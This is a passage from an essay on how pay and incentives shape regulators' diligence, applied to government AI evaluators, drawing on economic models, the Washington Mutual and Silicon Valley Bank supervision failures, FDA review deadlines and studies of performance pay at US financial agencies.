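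Olken's own experiment on village road projects in Indonesia shows that *p* is the chance of punishment, which can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. He raised the probability of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent in some villages, and the share of reported spending that was missing fell from about 28 per cent to 19 per cent. Some spending still went missing, possibly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that were too weak a basis for punishing anyone. The auditors checked the books and the road but not who had worked on it, and the audits led to more of the paid work going to officials' relatives.

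### Counting tests and judging catastrophes

People shift their effort towards work that is measured and rewarded, just as they shift misconduct towards areas that nobody checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this shift in effort to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Teachers may also cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

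In their model an employee divides attention between two tasks. The employer can measure only one of them, and can pay a bonus for it on top of a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom make three assumptions about the work:

- The employee cares about the total amount of effort, and not about how it is divided.
- The employee will do a certain amount without any bonus, because some work is pleasant.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so the whole job is worthless if it gets no attention.

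With no bonus, the employee works as much as they enjoy and is happy to divide that time between tasks as the employer asks. Even a small bonus makes an hour on the measured task pay more than an hour on the unmeasured one. The employee then spends every hour on the measured task, which makes the work worthless to the employer. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for an employee who doesn't mind an uncertain income.

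Part of an AI evaluator's job is running standard tests, which a manager can count. The rest is working out how a model might cause a catastrophe that no standard test covers, which can look like doing nothing. Suppose the evaluator has 40 hours in a week, and the value of the work is the hours spent on tests multiplied by the hours spent on judgment. An even split gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for each test pushes the evaluator towards spending all 40 hours on tests, which would double the number of tests the manager sees but reduce the value of the work to zero.

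An employer could instead reward evaluators for missing nothing, which is the outcome that matters, but misses are too rare to be a good measure of care. Suppose two evaluators each clear 50 models, one with a 1 per cent chance of a miss each time and the other with a 2 per cent chance. The more careful evaluator has a 61 per cent chance of a clean record and the other has a 36 per cent chance, so a bonus for a clean record would often go to the wrong person. Fifty models is already more than the British institute had reported testing after more than two years of work.

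Holmstrom and Milgrom have a formula for this as well. When tasks do not affect each other, the best bonus rate is

*a* = *B*′/(1 + *rC*″*σ*²).

Here *B*′ is the value of a little more effort, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, *C*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure. As the noise grows, the best bonus shrinks towards zero.

This is a good argument against paying evaluators by the test, but a weaker one that fixed salaries are adequate. It assumes that people do a useful amount of work for no extra money, which critics of fixed salaries doubt. The ten extra days in the example are past the point where the work is pleasant, so even in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage would not produce them.

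The all-or-nothing result also depends on treating hours as interchangeable. If an evaluator learns how a model behaves by running tests, and so finds the judgment easier, rewarding the tests does less damage and may even help. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general equations allow for this. In practice, this benefit probably comes from the first few dozen tests on a new model and not from the next thousand.

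Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to manage people without bonuses. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another. An AI safety body could pay a contractor by results to run the standard tests, and leave the judgment of catastrophic risks to salaried staff, who would have no measured target to meet. An employer can also limit activities that compete with the job, such as outside work. They find that limits on outside work should be strictest for people whose main work is hard to measure, which supports banning evaluators from paid consulting, even for clients unconnected to AI.

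Private companies behave as this theory predicts. The owner of a fast-food franchise typically keeps at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of an identical shop owned by the chain often has no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the franchisee owns the business and so has a reason to protect its value, which a hired manager might neglect if paid only for today's sales. So even private employers who care about results sometimes choose fixed pay.

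### Officials who avoid complaints

Even an official who will never receive a bonus or a bribe cares what other people think. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how this can make officials too generous to the industry they regulate.

The model has a regulator, a company and an outside audience, such as future employers or professional colleagues. The regulator must choose between a tough decision and a generous one. The right choice depends on the company's costs, which the company knows and the regulator has to estimate. Able regulators estimate better than less able ones, and each regulator knows which kind she is. The regulator wants both to decide correctly and to have the audience think she is able.

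The company can't pay the regulator, but it can complain about her. It lets her know that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keep quiet about generous decisions, right or wrong. An able regulator doesn't mind, because tough decisions give her a chance to show that she is usually right. A less able regulator knows that a tough decision, unlike a generous one, will expose her lack of ability.

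A less able regulator can't always decide in the company's favor, though. If less able regulators never made tough decisions, the audience would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and she would want to make one. In equilibrium, she sometimes follows her evidence and sometimes gives the company what it wants regardless of the evidence. This bias grows the more she cares about her reputation relative to doing the job well.

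AI developers are well placed to use this threat. A company knows at once that a regulator has delayed its model, and it has good reason to say so publicly if the delay was a mistake. When a regulator wrongly clears a model, the company keeps quiet and nobody else may find out for years. This pushes officials toward approving models, which counters the incentive to refuse everything. Which pressure is stronger depends on which mistakes people can see, and before a disaster has happened, they are more likely to see mistaken delays than mistaken approvals.

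Leaver tested the theory on the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When an electricity company's costs fall, a commission ought to make the tough decision to open a review and cut the company's prices. Commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about their next job, so Leaver predicted that they would open more of these reviews. The theory of regulatory capture predicts fewer, because a company can build a corrupt relationship with a commissioner who stays longer.

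The data supported her theory. In the working paper, Leaver (2007) estimated that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest, and had no effect where they were highest. Each additional year of term was associated with a saving of around $20 a year for the average household. States chose their own term lengths, so other differences between states could explain part of this, although Leaver used statistical methods meant to reduce that problem. Electricity commissioners also had decades of cost data to work with, which AI evaluators lack.

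If Leaver is right, some common protections against capture have a drawback. She recommends longer terms and fewer mid-career professionals who are anxious about their peers and their next employer. Britain's 24-month appointments and the American idea of "tours of duty" would both increase that anxiety.

Even without a change to contracts, the bias in the model disappears if the audience can judge both generous and tough decisions, because a less able regulator can no longer hide a lack of ability by being generous. For an AI safety body, this would mean publishing the reasons for clearing an AI model in as much detail as the reasons for raising an alarm. Critics outside government can help too. Leaver's model includes only one company that can complain, but Leaver expects the bias to shrink as other informed groups join in. If a third-party evaluator finds a danger that the government missed,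 the regulator cannot silence the complaint by being generous to the company.

### What mission motivation can replace

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) explains why employers of committed people might not need bonuses. In its model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the employee's effort is the probability that it succeeds. The employee puts in effort equal to the bonus for success plus the value they personally place on success, so caring about the result is a perfect substitute for a bonus.

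When an employee has no good outside offers, the employer does best by paying a bonus for success equal to half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the employee. Suppose success is worth 0.4 to the employer, in the model's units. An employee who doesn't care about success gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. One who values it at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. One who values it at 0.5, more than the employer does, gets no bonus and succeeds half the time.

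Organisations with the smallest bonuses can therefore have the hardest-working staff, even though in the model a larger bonus still makes any given person work harder. So a comparison between a diligent agency that pays fixed salaries and a less diligent company that pays large bonuses is poor evidence about what would happen if either changed its pay.

Good outside offers change the result because the employer then has to pay more. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer does this through a larger bonus, though the bonus is smaller for employees who are more committed to the work. AI evaluators have good outside offers, but Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see whether the project succeeded. When nobody can tell for years whether an evaluation was right, the employer has little choice but to raise the fixed salary, as Britain has done.

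Other economists argue that bonuses can damage the commitment they are supposed to supplement. *The efficiency of moral character* adds a "lying cost" to the standard model, meaning the discomfort an honest person feels at misreporting. When that discomfort is strong enough, a fixed wage becomes the best contract. University of Technology Sydney's *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) reports that this work also implies that offering incentive pay can signal distrust and so make people less honest. That would matter for evaluators, whose managers depend on them to report what they found. The result is theoretical, though, and depends on hiring people who are already honest.

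Staff are also committed to a particular mission, which the government can change. Besley and Ghatak warn that motivation in public bodies can easily fall when new politicians impose new policies. Someone who took a pay cut to look for catastrophic risks might not work as hard if the agency were told to promote the industry. They also expect organisations full of like-minded people to resist change. Evaluators who joined because of one danger could be slow to take another seriously, and might enjoy finding dangers more than ruling them out.

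*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) finds that a job people enjoy for its own sake can end up with less able staff. To take an invented example, suppose AI companies pay £300,000 a year to an able person and £150,000 to someone who gets half as much done, and that both would accept £50,000 less to work for the public. A public agency can hire the able person for £250,000, or get the same amount of work from two of the less able people for £200,000 in total, so it hires the two.

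In their model, this outcome is efficient in the limited sense that no feasible change would make some people better off without making others worse off, so it is not a mistake by the government. But the outcome gets worse in a boom, like the very large one AI companies are in now, because the industry hires away the most able regulators and misconduct increases.

The calculation also assumes that two less able people can replace one able person. That may be true of checking paperwork, but it seems much less likely for finding a dangerous ability that a model's own developers have missed. An agency that saves £50,000 by hiring the cheaper pair for that work could end up with no one who can do it.

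## What reviews of past regulatory failures found

In theory, an official on a fixed salary may well skip the last ten days of testing. Official investigations of failed banks help show whether real supervisors behave like that, because investigators can read internal emails and question examiners. A supervisor who failed to act might have missed the danger, misunderstood it, lacked the power to stop it, or had too little reason to try. Only the last of these would support the case against fixed salaries, and even then the missing reason might not be money.

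### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank known as WaMu, had $307 billion in assets when the government closed it on 25 September 2008. This was the largest bank failure in American history. In 2005 its managers had begun moving from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to much riskier loans, some of which they expected to be several times as profitable. One type let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debt grew. WaMu made 73 per cent of those loans without asking for proof of income. In 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers.

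WaMu's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), knew about most of this. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, reports that OTS examiners sent the bank 545 findings between 2003 and 2008. They called the bank's checks on borrowers less than satisfactory in 2003, 2004 and 2005. In 2005 they also warned that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk", which was a good description of what went wrong two years later.

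The examiners weren't short of time either. The four examinations that began between March 2005 and September 2007 took 123,123 hours, about a year of full-time work for sixty people.

Even so, OTS rated WaMu 2 on a five-point scale every year from 2001 to 2007, a rating that meant "fundamentally sound". It lowered the rating to 3 on 27 February 2008, about seven months before the bank collapsed, and to 4 on 18 September, a week before. Tung and Henderson wrongly claim in their article for the Cato Institute that WaMu kept its 2 rating until six days before the collapse. Even the first downgrade came after WaMu had lost $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007, so its managers learned little from it that they didn't already know from the bank's accounts. From 2005 to 2007, while the examiners were repeating their criticisms, the bank made almost $618 billion in home loans.

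OTS was also poor at checking whether WaMu had fixed the problems examiners found. It relied mainly on the bank's own tracking system. Examiners were supposed to sign the system's status reports, but the inspectors general found signatures on only three of the eight they reviewed. They also asked OTS about 39 serious criticisms that still looked open. OTS could show that 16 were closed. Another 16 dated from 2008 and were unresolved when the bank failed. For the other seven, OTS either had no evidence or said newer findings had replaced them. Examiners explained that WaMu would often replace the manager responsible for a problem and then ask for time for the new manager to settle in.

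OTS could have issued a formal order over the lending that ruined WaMu, as it did in October 2007 over the bank's controls on money laundering, but it never did. When it finally asked for a resolution from WaMu's board in March 2008, the bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted the text. Two OTS regional managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their director approved it anyway. OTS and WaMu negotiated a stronger agreement that summer. WaMu asked OTS to drop a requirement that a consultant review the board's oversight, and OTS agreed, although its examiners had criticised the board for years. OTS signed the agreement on 7 September, 18 days before it closed the bank.

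When the inspectors general asked the examiners why they had not lowered WaMu's rating for loan quality earlier, the examiners said a downgrade would have been difficult because the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying. Under OTS's own handbook, examiners were not supposed to accept that excuse. An AI evaluator could easily be in the same position after finding a serious weakness in a model that millions of people already use without apparent harm.

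### Was it the examiners' pay?

Tung and Henderson infer that the examiners lacked an incentive to confront the bank, since they had the information, expertise and resources to do so.

Tung and Henderson add in *Pay for Regulator Performance* that secrecy made this worse. When an environmental or securities regulator fails to act against an obvious violator, the public can often see it. Bank ratings are confidential, partly to avoid causing runs, so hardly anyone outside could tell that the ratings WaMu's examiners gave didn't match their written findings. Tung and Henderson also point out that the permanent examiners of the largest banks have offices inside the bank and spend much of their working lives there.

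Other failures seem to fit. The Treasury's inspector general found that OTS "did not react in a timely and forceful manner" to repeated signs of trouble at NetBank, whose collapse Tung and Henderson put at $2.5 billion. OTS also supervised IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender whose failure in July 2008 used up 24 per cent of the federal deposit insurance fund. OTS had rated IndyMac "fundamentally sound" until shortly before it failed. But the inspector general, quoted in the Cato Institute article, found that examiners "did not identify or sufficiently address the core weaknesses". If they missed some of the weaknesses, the problem was partly a lack of information or skill.

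The examiners' pay was also less fixed than the diagnosis implies. Tung and Henderson report that OTS and two other bank regulators paid nearly $20 million in retention and performance bonuses between 2003 and 2006. They dismiss these bonuses as discretionary and one-sided, since nobody had to return one when a bank later failed. That criticism is fair, but it means the cases are evidence about weak performance pay as well as its absence.

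The economist Eric Rasmusen (2011) raised a more serious objection in comments on a draft of their paper. He called it a good paper but said it had one big flaw, because it did not separate the examiners from the policy of their agency. If examiners were doing what their superiors wanted, changing their pay would not have helped. He pointed to an episode in the draft. Around 2006, federal regulators issued a mild warning about banks concentrating too heavily on property loans, then backed down after the industry sent thousands of objections. Rasmusen took this as a sign that the trouble was in Washington, where the agencies set policy, and not among examiners in the field.

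Senate investigators had already found evidence for his view. *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' April 2010 summary of its findings, reports that one WaMu examiner said loans without proof of income should never have been allowed. OTS management told him this was not the agency's policy. When another official called a similar product unsafe, the regional office dismissed him as a "lone ranger". The investigators described examiners who were "frustrated and demoralized" because they could not stop practices they knew to be unsafe.

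The leaders of OTS had their own reason to be lenient with WaMu, whose fees covered 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's budget. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) quotes an email in which the OTS director called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent".

Another email Levin quoted is harder to classify. In it, the examiner in charge at WaMu told his bosses in 2005 that it was hard to justify much more than "constantly nagging" the bank, since it had not suffered real losses. Tung and Henderson could argue that an examiner who stood to lose money from a later failure would have pushed harder. He might have, but he would have faced the same superiors who overruled his colleagues. If pay was the problem at OTS, the pay of the director and regional managers probably mattered more than his.

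### The insurer and the investors

The objection to fixed salaries implies that an insurer would have been more careful. WaMu's insurer was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that guarantees bank deposits from a fund that banks pay into. The FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu in 2008 would have cost about $41.5 billion, nearly the whole fund.

The FDIC noticed the danger somewhat earlier. Its staff kept a separate risk rating for WaMu, which they lowered slightly in 2004, again in mid-2007 and twice more in the first half of 2008. But the FDIC did not dispute the OTS rating until 2008. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General report that FDIC examiners had thought the rating of 2 was right because, as OTS also reasoned, the risky loans had not yet gone bad.

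The FDIC also could not behave like a normal insurer. Its rules tied premiums to the OTS rating and the bank's capital, and from 2003 to 2006 they prevented it from charging WaMu anything. It could send extra examiners only if it first showed OTS that the bank was risky, which was hard to do without seeing the bank's records. In 2007 OTS refused to let it read WaMu's home loan files. The FDIC could have acted against WaMu without OTS's support, but a senior official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that other agencies would have seen this as an "act of war".

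This is an imperfect test of how a private insurer would behave, because FDIC staff were on government salaries too. But it shows that an organisation with billions at stake can be as optimistic as a regulator with nothing at stake, and that an insurer needs access to records and control over its prices before its incentives can do much good. Private investors also misjudged the risk. A group led by the Texas Pacific Group put $7 billion into WaMu's parent company in April 2008, less than six months before the bank failed. They had a strong financial reason to judge the risk well, and OTS examiners had by then been criticising the bank's lending for at least five years.

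### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with large uninsured deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, when regulators closed it.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reviewed its own performance within weeks of the bank's failure. Parts of the review closely resemble the WaMu report. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. They had rated the bank's ability to meet withdrawals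 "strong" until August 2022.

But these supervisors also lacked resources that WaMu's examiners had. Until 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners generally came from a pool that handled smaller banks, and they may not have had the right experience. The hours they spent on the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing rapidly. They noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. Higher rewards for diligence would not have given them the missing experience, but might have led someone to ask for more staff sooner.

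Agency policy mattered here too, though less directly than at OTS. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Later that year a new team considered rating the bank's management deficient but decided it lacked the support to do so, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before.

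The Federal Reserve also reported that its Washington staff rated the San Francisco office's programmes for supervising regional and large banks "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they praised the office's team supervising Silicon Valley Bank for superior ability. An annual bonus based on these grades would have rewarded the supervisors in the year before the bank collapsed. Performance pay depends on managers recognising good work, and the managers who would have decided these bonuses did not see that the team was misjudging the bank.

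Some critics reject the idea that the supervisors were too timid. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that they were "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. The list of open findings partly supports this. By my count of its categories, thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security, while only seven concerned interest rates or the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. If the witness is right, rewarding supervisors for toughness might have produced even more findings on matters such as data security.

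The Federal Reserve found no single cause and said that causes are hard to separate using one event. Its conclusions were not especially new. An earlier report on bank supervision, which it summarised in the same review, had already found that supervisors were too deferential when banks were profitable and that seeking consensus delayed them.

The FDIC reached a similar conclusion about its own supervision of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. It said it "could have acted sooner and more forcefully", according to a passage quoted by JD Supra, a legal news service. The FDIC was Signature's main federal supervisor as well as its insurer, so OTS could not have obstructed it this time.

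The debate over Silicon Valley Bank's failure continues. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had hired outsiders to re-examine what she called "a failure of supervision". The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that Federal Reserve staff did the first review quickly and with a limited scope. In June 2026, a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned the new reviewer's independence because of its connection to Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening of bank rules in 2019. Bowman had voted for those changes, which the first review partly blamed. In July, another letter from the committee cited a Politico report that the reviewer wanted an extension and new terms.

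### Why failures can't isolate the effect of pay

Case reports are good for ruling out explanations of a failure. The WaMu files, for example, show that OTS knew about the bank's poor lending and had the power to act. Case reports also record who overruled whom, which a statistical study would probably miss.

These reviews are much weaker evidence about pay, because investigators study the banks that failed. Suppose examiners are slow to act at 100 shaky banks, and five of the banks fail. Investigators will find slow examiners at all five, but nobody will review the 95 surviving banks where examiners were also slow. Almost all the examiners had mostly fixed pay, whether their banks failed or survived. To learn how pay affects supervision, we would need to compare supervisors who were paid differently but faced similar banks.

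The examiners' warnings about WaMu look decisive in hindsight, but examiners presumably also write alarming things about banks that go on to prosper. The inspectors general accepted that it was speculative to say tougher action would have saved WaMu.

These investigations also cover only dangers that regulators missed. An examiner who needlessly stops a sound bank from lending rarely prompts an official inquiry. To study the harm from false alarms, we have to look at a regulator whose refusals have more visible consequences.

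### Drug approval and the opposite error

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. If it approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress may demand an explanation. Delaying a drug that works is less likely to draw blame, because patients die of the disease they already had and their families may never learn that a treatment was on the way. An official who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore be too strict. Patient groups push for faster approval, most effectively when a disease is deadly and patients are organised.

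*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated how strict the agency should be. A drug trial conventionally allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Lowering that chance protects patients from useless drugs and their side effects, but makes a trial of a given size more likely to reject a drug that works. The researchers calculated the threshold that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases.

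For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24 to 28 per cent, roughly ten times as lenient as the convention. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was too lenient. These figures depend on assumptions about how many candidate drugs work and how much harm a useless one does. The FDA can be more flexible than the conventional threshold, especially with fatal diseases, so its decisions may be closer to the ideal than that threshold is.

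If they are even roughly right, a general push towards speed or caution would improve some decisions and worsen others. For example, a bonus for approving drugs faster might help patients with pancreatic cancer and hurt those with prostate cancer. The same is probably true of AI evaluation.

The FDA also shows what can happen when a regulator has an easily measured target. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency committed to deadlines for finishing them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise.

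FDA staff disputed the data within months. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors and reported weaker associations, but defended their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems.

Haste is one possible explanation, but the difficulty of the drugs is another. Reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, so more of the doubtful ones may still be waiting at the deadline, and some of those would have caused trouble even after a longer review. The pattern is still a reason to be wary of rewarding AI evaluators for finishing on time. They often work to a launch date the developer chose, and a bonus for meeting it would give them a personal reason to stop testing before answering the hardest questions.

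## What happened when public servants' pay was changed

Between 1981 and 2006, nine American financial regulatory agencies replaced nearly automatic annual raises with raises that depended on a manager's rating. The agencies switched at different times, so *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) could use payroll records for about 30,000 regulators to compare staff who had just moved to performance pay with people in the same occupation at agencies that hadn't. The study is probably the closest thing to a test of what would happen if a government put its AI evaluators on performance pay.

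One of the nine agencies was OTS, Washington Mutual's regulator. It adopted performance pay in 1991, so its examiners' raises and bonuses both depended on their managers' opinions of them. In 2006 employees with either of the two lowest ratings got no raise. If a government adopted performance pay for AI evaluators, their pay would probably also depend on a manager's annual opinion.

### Comparing agencies that switched with agencies that had not

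Under its new system, the FDIC sorted most staff into four pay groups and allowed no more than a quarter of them into the top one. In 2007 the Internal Revenue Service, under its own new system, gave a 6.5 per cent raise to employees it rated "Outstanding" and no raise to those in the bottom category. The agencies wanted people to work harder and hoped to keep their best staff from leaving for banks and law firms.

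Chen and colleagues compared lawyers at agencies that changed their pay systems with lawyers at other regulators in the same years. Looking only at the years before and after a reform would be misleading. If law firms were hiring, for example, lawyers would have left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) however it paid them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the share of lawyers leaving each year rises from 8 to 12 per cent at an agency that switches, and from 8 to 9 per cent at agencies that have not switched. The hiring boom probably explains one percentage point of the increase, which leaves three for the new pay system. The researchers made this kind of comparison over the three years before and after each reform and combined the results, adjusting for people's earlier pay and length of service.

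This method works only if the agencies would have followed similar paths without the pay reforms. That is plausible because the timing of each agency's switch depended mostly on when Congress let it set its own pay. Congress gave several agencies that power in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, but didn't give it to the SEC until shortly before the SEC switched in 2002. Before the reforms, people were also leaving the agencies that were about to switch at about the same rate as the others. However, the study's thirty thousand people worked at only ten agencies, one of which never switched, so an unrelated upheaval at two or three agencies could still distort the result.

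### More departures and wider pay gaps

Departures rose after the reforms. In a typical year about 8 per cent of these regulators left government, and performance pay raised that share by 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points, an increase of 43 to 57 per cent. Retirement doesn't explain the increase, since about 94 per cent of it came from people aged 60 or younger.

Chen and colleagues describe the exits as voluntary, but they count anyone who had left the government by the following year. Some people may have left because they took a bad rating as a sign that their manager wanted them to go. The effect peaked within two years and had shrunk by the end of the third, which looks more like a one-off departure of people who disliked the new system than a permanent rise in turnover.

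If the same thing happened at an institute with 100 technical staff, it would lose about 12 people a year instead of 8 for the first couple of years. An institute that hires mainly on two-year contracts already loses more than that. Losing any of its few permanent staff would do more damage, because they remember how earlier evaluations went wrong.

Average pay did not change significantly, but pay became more unequal. The gap between regulators at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay widened from about $122,000 to $160,000 in 2023 dollars. In most of the estimates, the chance of a large pay cut, defined as a loss of at least 2.95 per cent after inflation, roughly doubled. Many of these cuts were probably missed raises; a salary frozen in a year of 4 per cent inflation would count as a large cut.

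People who left after the reforms also got better jobs. Their starting salaries in the private sector were an estimated 53 per cent higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies, and their total pay, including bonuses, was an estimated 69 per cent higher. The data come from the company Revelio Labs, which estimates pay from a person's job title, employer and location, so they are stronger evidence that leavers moved into better-paid kinds of job than of what any of them earned.

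Chen and colleagues think performance pay made regulators more valuable to industry, because those who worked harder learned more, and outside employers could tell from promotions and merit raises who was good. That may be right, but leavers' salaries could also have risen because performance pay changed who left. If the leavers were mostly average before a reform and the most sought-after people afterwards, their salaries would rise even if nobody's prospects had improved. In both cases the agency loses the people industry most wants, although we can't tell from the data whether they were also its most careful regulators.

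### Who left and who stayed

The increase in departures was much larger in some groups than in others.

| Group of regulators | Increase in the yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|
| In agencies where more staff found appraisal standards unclear | 3.8 points |
| In agencies where fewer staff did | No detectable increase |
| With few colleagues in the same office and occupation | 4.1 points |
| With many such colleagues | 2.6 points |
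| Paid less than their background predicted before the reform | 3.9 points |
| Paid more than their background predicted | 1.5 points |
| Hired during a recession | 5.2 points |
| Hired at other times | 2.9 points, which could be chance |

People seem to have left when they didn't trust the ratings. A manager can compare twenty similar lawyers to tell whether one is bad at the job or just had a bad year, but has to guess when there are only two. People the old system had underpaid may have expected the new one to treat them no better.

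Chen and colleagues treat being hired in a recession as a sign of weak attachment to public service, since people hired then may have joined only because they couldn't find other work. They also compared people by how much salary they had given up to join, and the extra departures came from those who had given up little. They found no increase in departures among those who had given up a lot, but the estimate is very imprecise because they had earlier salaries for only a small part of the sample.

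AI evaluators share some of these traits with the leavers and others with the stayers. They have few close colleagues, and a manager can't easily judge whether a test that found nothing was thorough, which suggests they would dislike a rating system even more than bank examiners did. But many have taken a large pay cut to do this work, which suggests they would put up with more before leaving. That is less reassuring than it seems, because few bank examiners ever had an outside offer as good as an AI company's.

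### More documents from those who stayed

Performance pay seems to have made regulators produce more. The Federal Register, the American government's official journal, has listed the people behind each new rule since 2000. Chen and colleagues matched those names to 724 people on the payroll. After their agencies switched to performance pay, these regulators worked on about 75 per cent more new regulatory documents, and their chance of working on at least one in a given year rose by 62 to 68 per cent.

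Part of the increase may have nothing to do with pay. The estimate relies on the reforms at the SEC, the FDIC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, because the other reforms came too early. In 2002, the year the SEC changed its pay system, Congress responded to the Enron scandal by passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which ordered the SEC to write a long list of new rules. Other regulators had no such list. The Act can't explain the increases at the other two agencies, but it makes the combined estimate less convincing.

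A more basic problem is that a count of documents doesn't measure how good the rules were. A correction to a reporting form counts as much as a rule that prevents a bank run or a rule that the agency should never have proposed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the quality of what the agencies provided to the public. The nearest equivalent for an AI safety body would be the number of evaluation reports it completes. An evaluator who finishes 75 per cent more reports may be working harder, or may be stopping each investigation sooner. Economic theory predicts that evaluators will stop sooner if their employer rewards them for the number of reports they finish.

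The evidence that performance pay leads staff to leave is stronger than the evidence that it improves their work, because researchers can count departures directly, but documents are only a rough sign of useful effort.

### The reform for senior executives

In 2004 the federal government made a similar change for its Senior Executive Service, the career officials who rank just below political appointees. Managers had rated most of these executives "outstanding", and raises were almost automatic. The reform tied raises to appraisals and let agencies with approved appraisal systems set a higher maximum salary. Chen and colleagues found that departures then rose by 39 to 41 per cent.

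The reform affected hundreds of agencies at once, so trouble at one of them can't explain this result. But the comparison group oddly consists of managers at agencies outside the executive system, including the Smithsonian Institution and the U.S. Tax Court. Someone who runs part of a large department probably has different job prospects from a museum manager, and those prospects may have changed differently after 2004.

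The researchers also used the executives' records to build a mathematical model of how officials decide how hard to work and when to leave. They chose executives over financial regulators because their method suits a single reform better than nine separate ones. In the model, an official gets a basic salary that grows with experience, plus a reward for productivity, but total pay can't exceed a government cap. Productivity depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The official compares this job with a private one, whose value is

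*o* = *φw*/*θ*.

Here *w* is the private wage for someone with the same experience and productivity, *φ* adjusts it for the general pay gap between the sectors, and *θ* measures how strongly the official prefers government work. The researchers estimated *θ* at 2.11 for executives between 1996 and 2012. An executive who could earn $282,000 in a private job would therefore value that job at about $134,000 and be content with a government salary of $225,000.

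Performance-related pay made up about 9 per cent of executives' pay over the whole period and 24 per cent in the years after the reform. Executives put in 4.5 per cent more effort after the reform. Their average preference for government work was also stronger, which is consistent with less committed executives having left.

The model can estimate what other pay policies would do. A 1 per cent increase in the weight on performance raises effort by 0.11 per cent and departures by 0.8 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in the pay cap lowers departures by 1 per cent but raises effort by only 0.02 per cent. A government could therefore combine the two, raising the cap enough to offset the departures that performance pay causes. Making the work less tiring, for instance with AI tools, also raises effort in the model, but it makes more people leave because private employers pay more for the extra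 productivity.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. In the model, a 0.1 per cent fall in *θ* raises departures by more than 6 per cent, which is an implausibly large response to a tiny change in how officials feel about their jobs. The model also assumes that officials would be just as productive at a private employer, which is a stretch for someone who runs a federal department but fairly realistic for an engineer who tests AI models.

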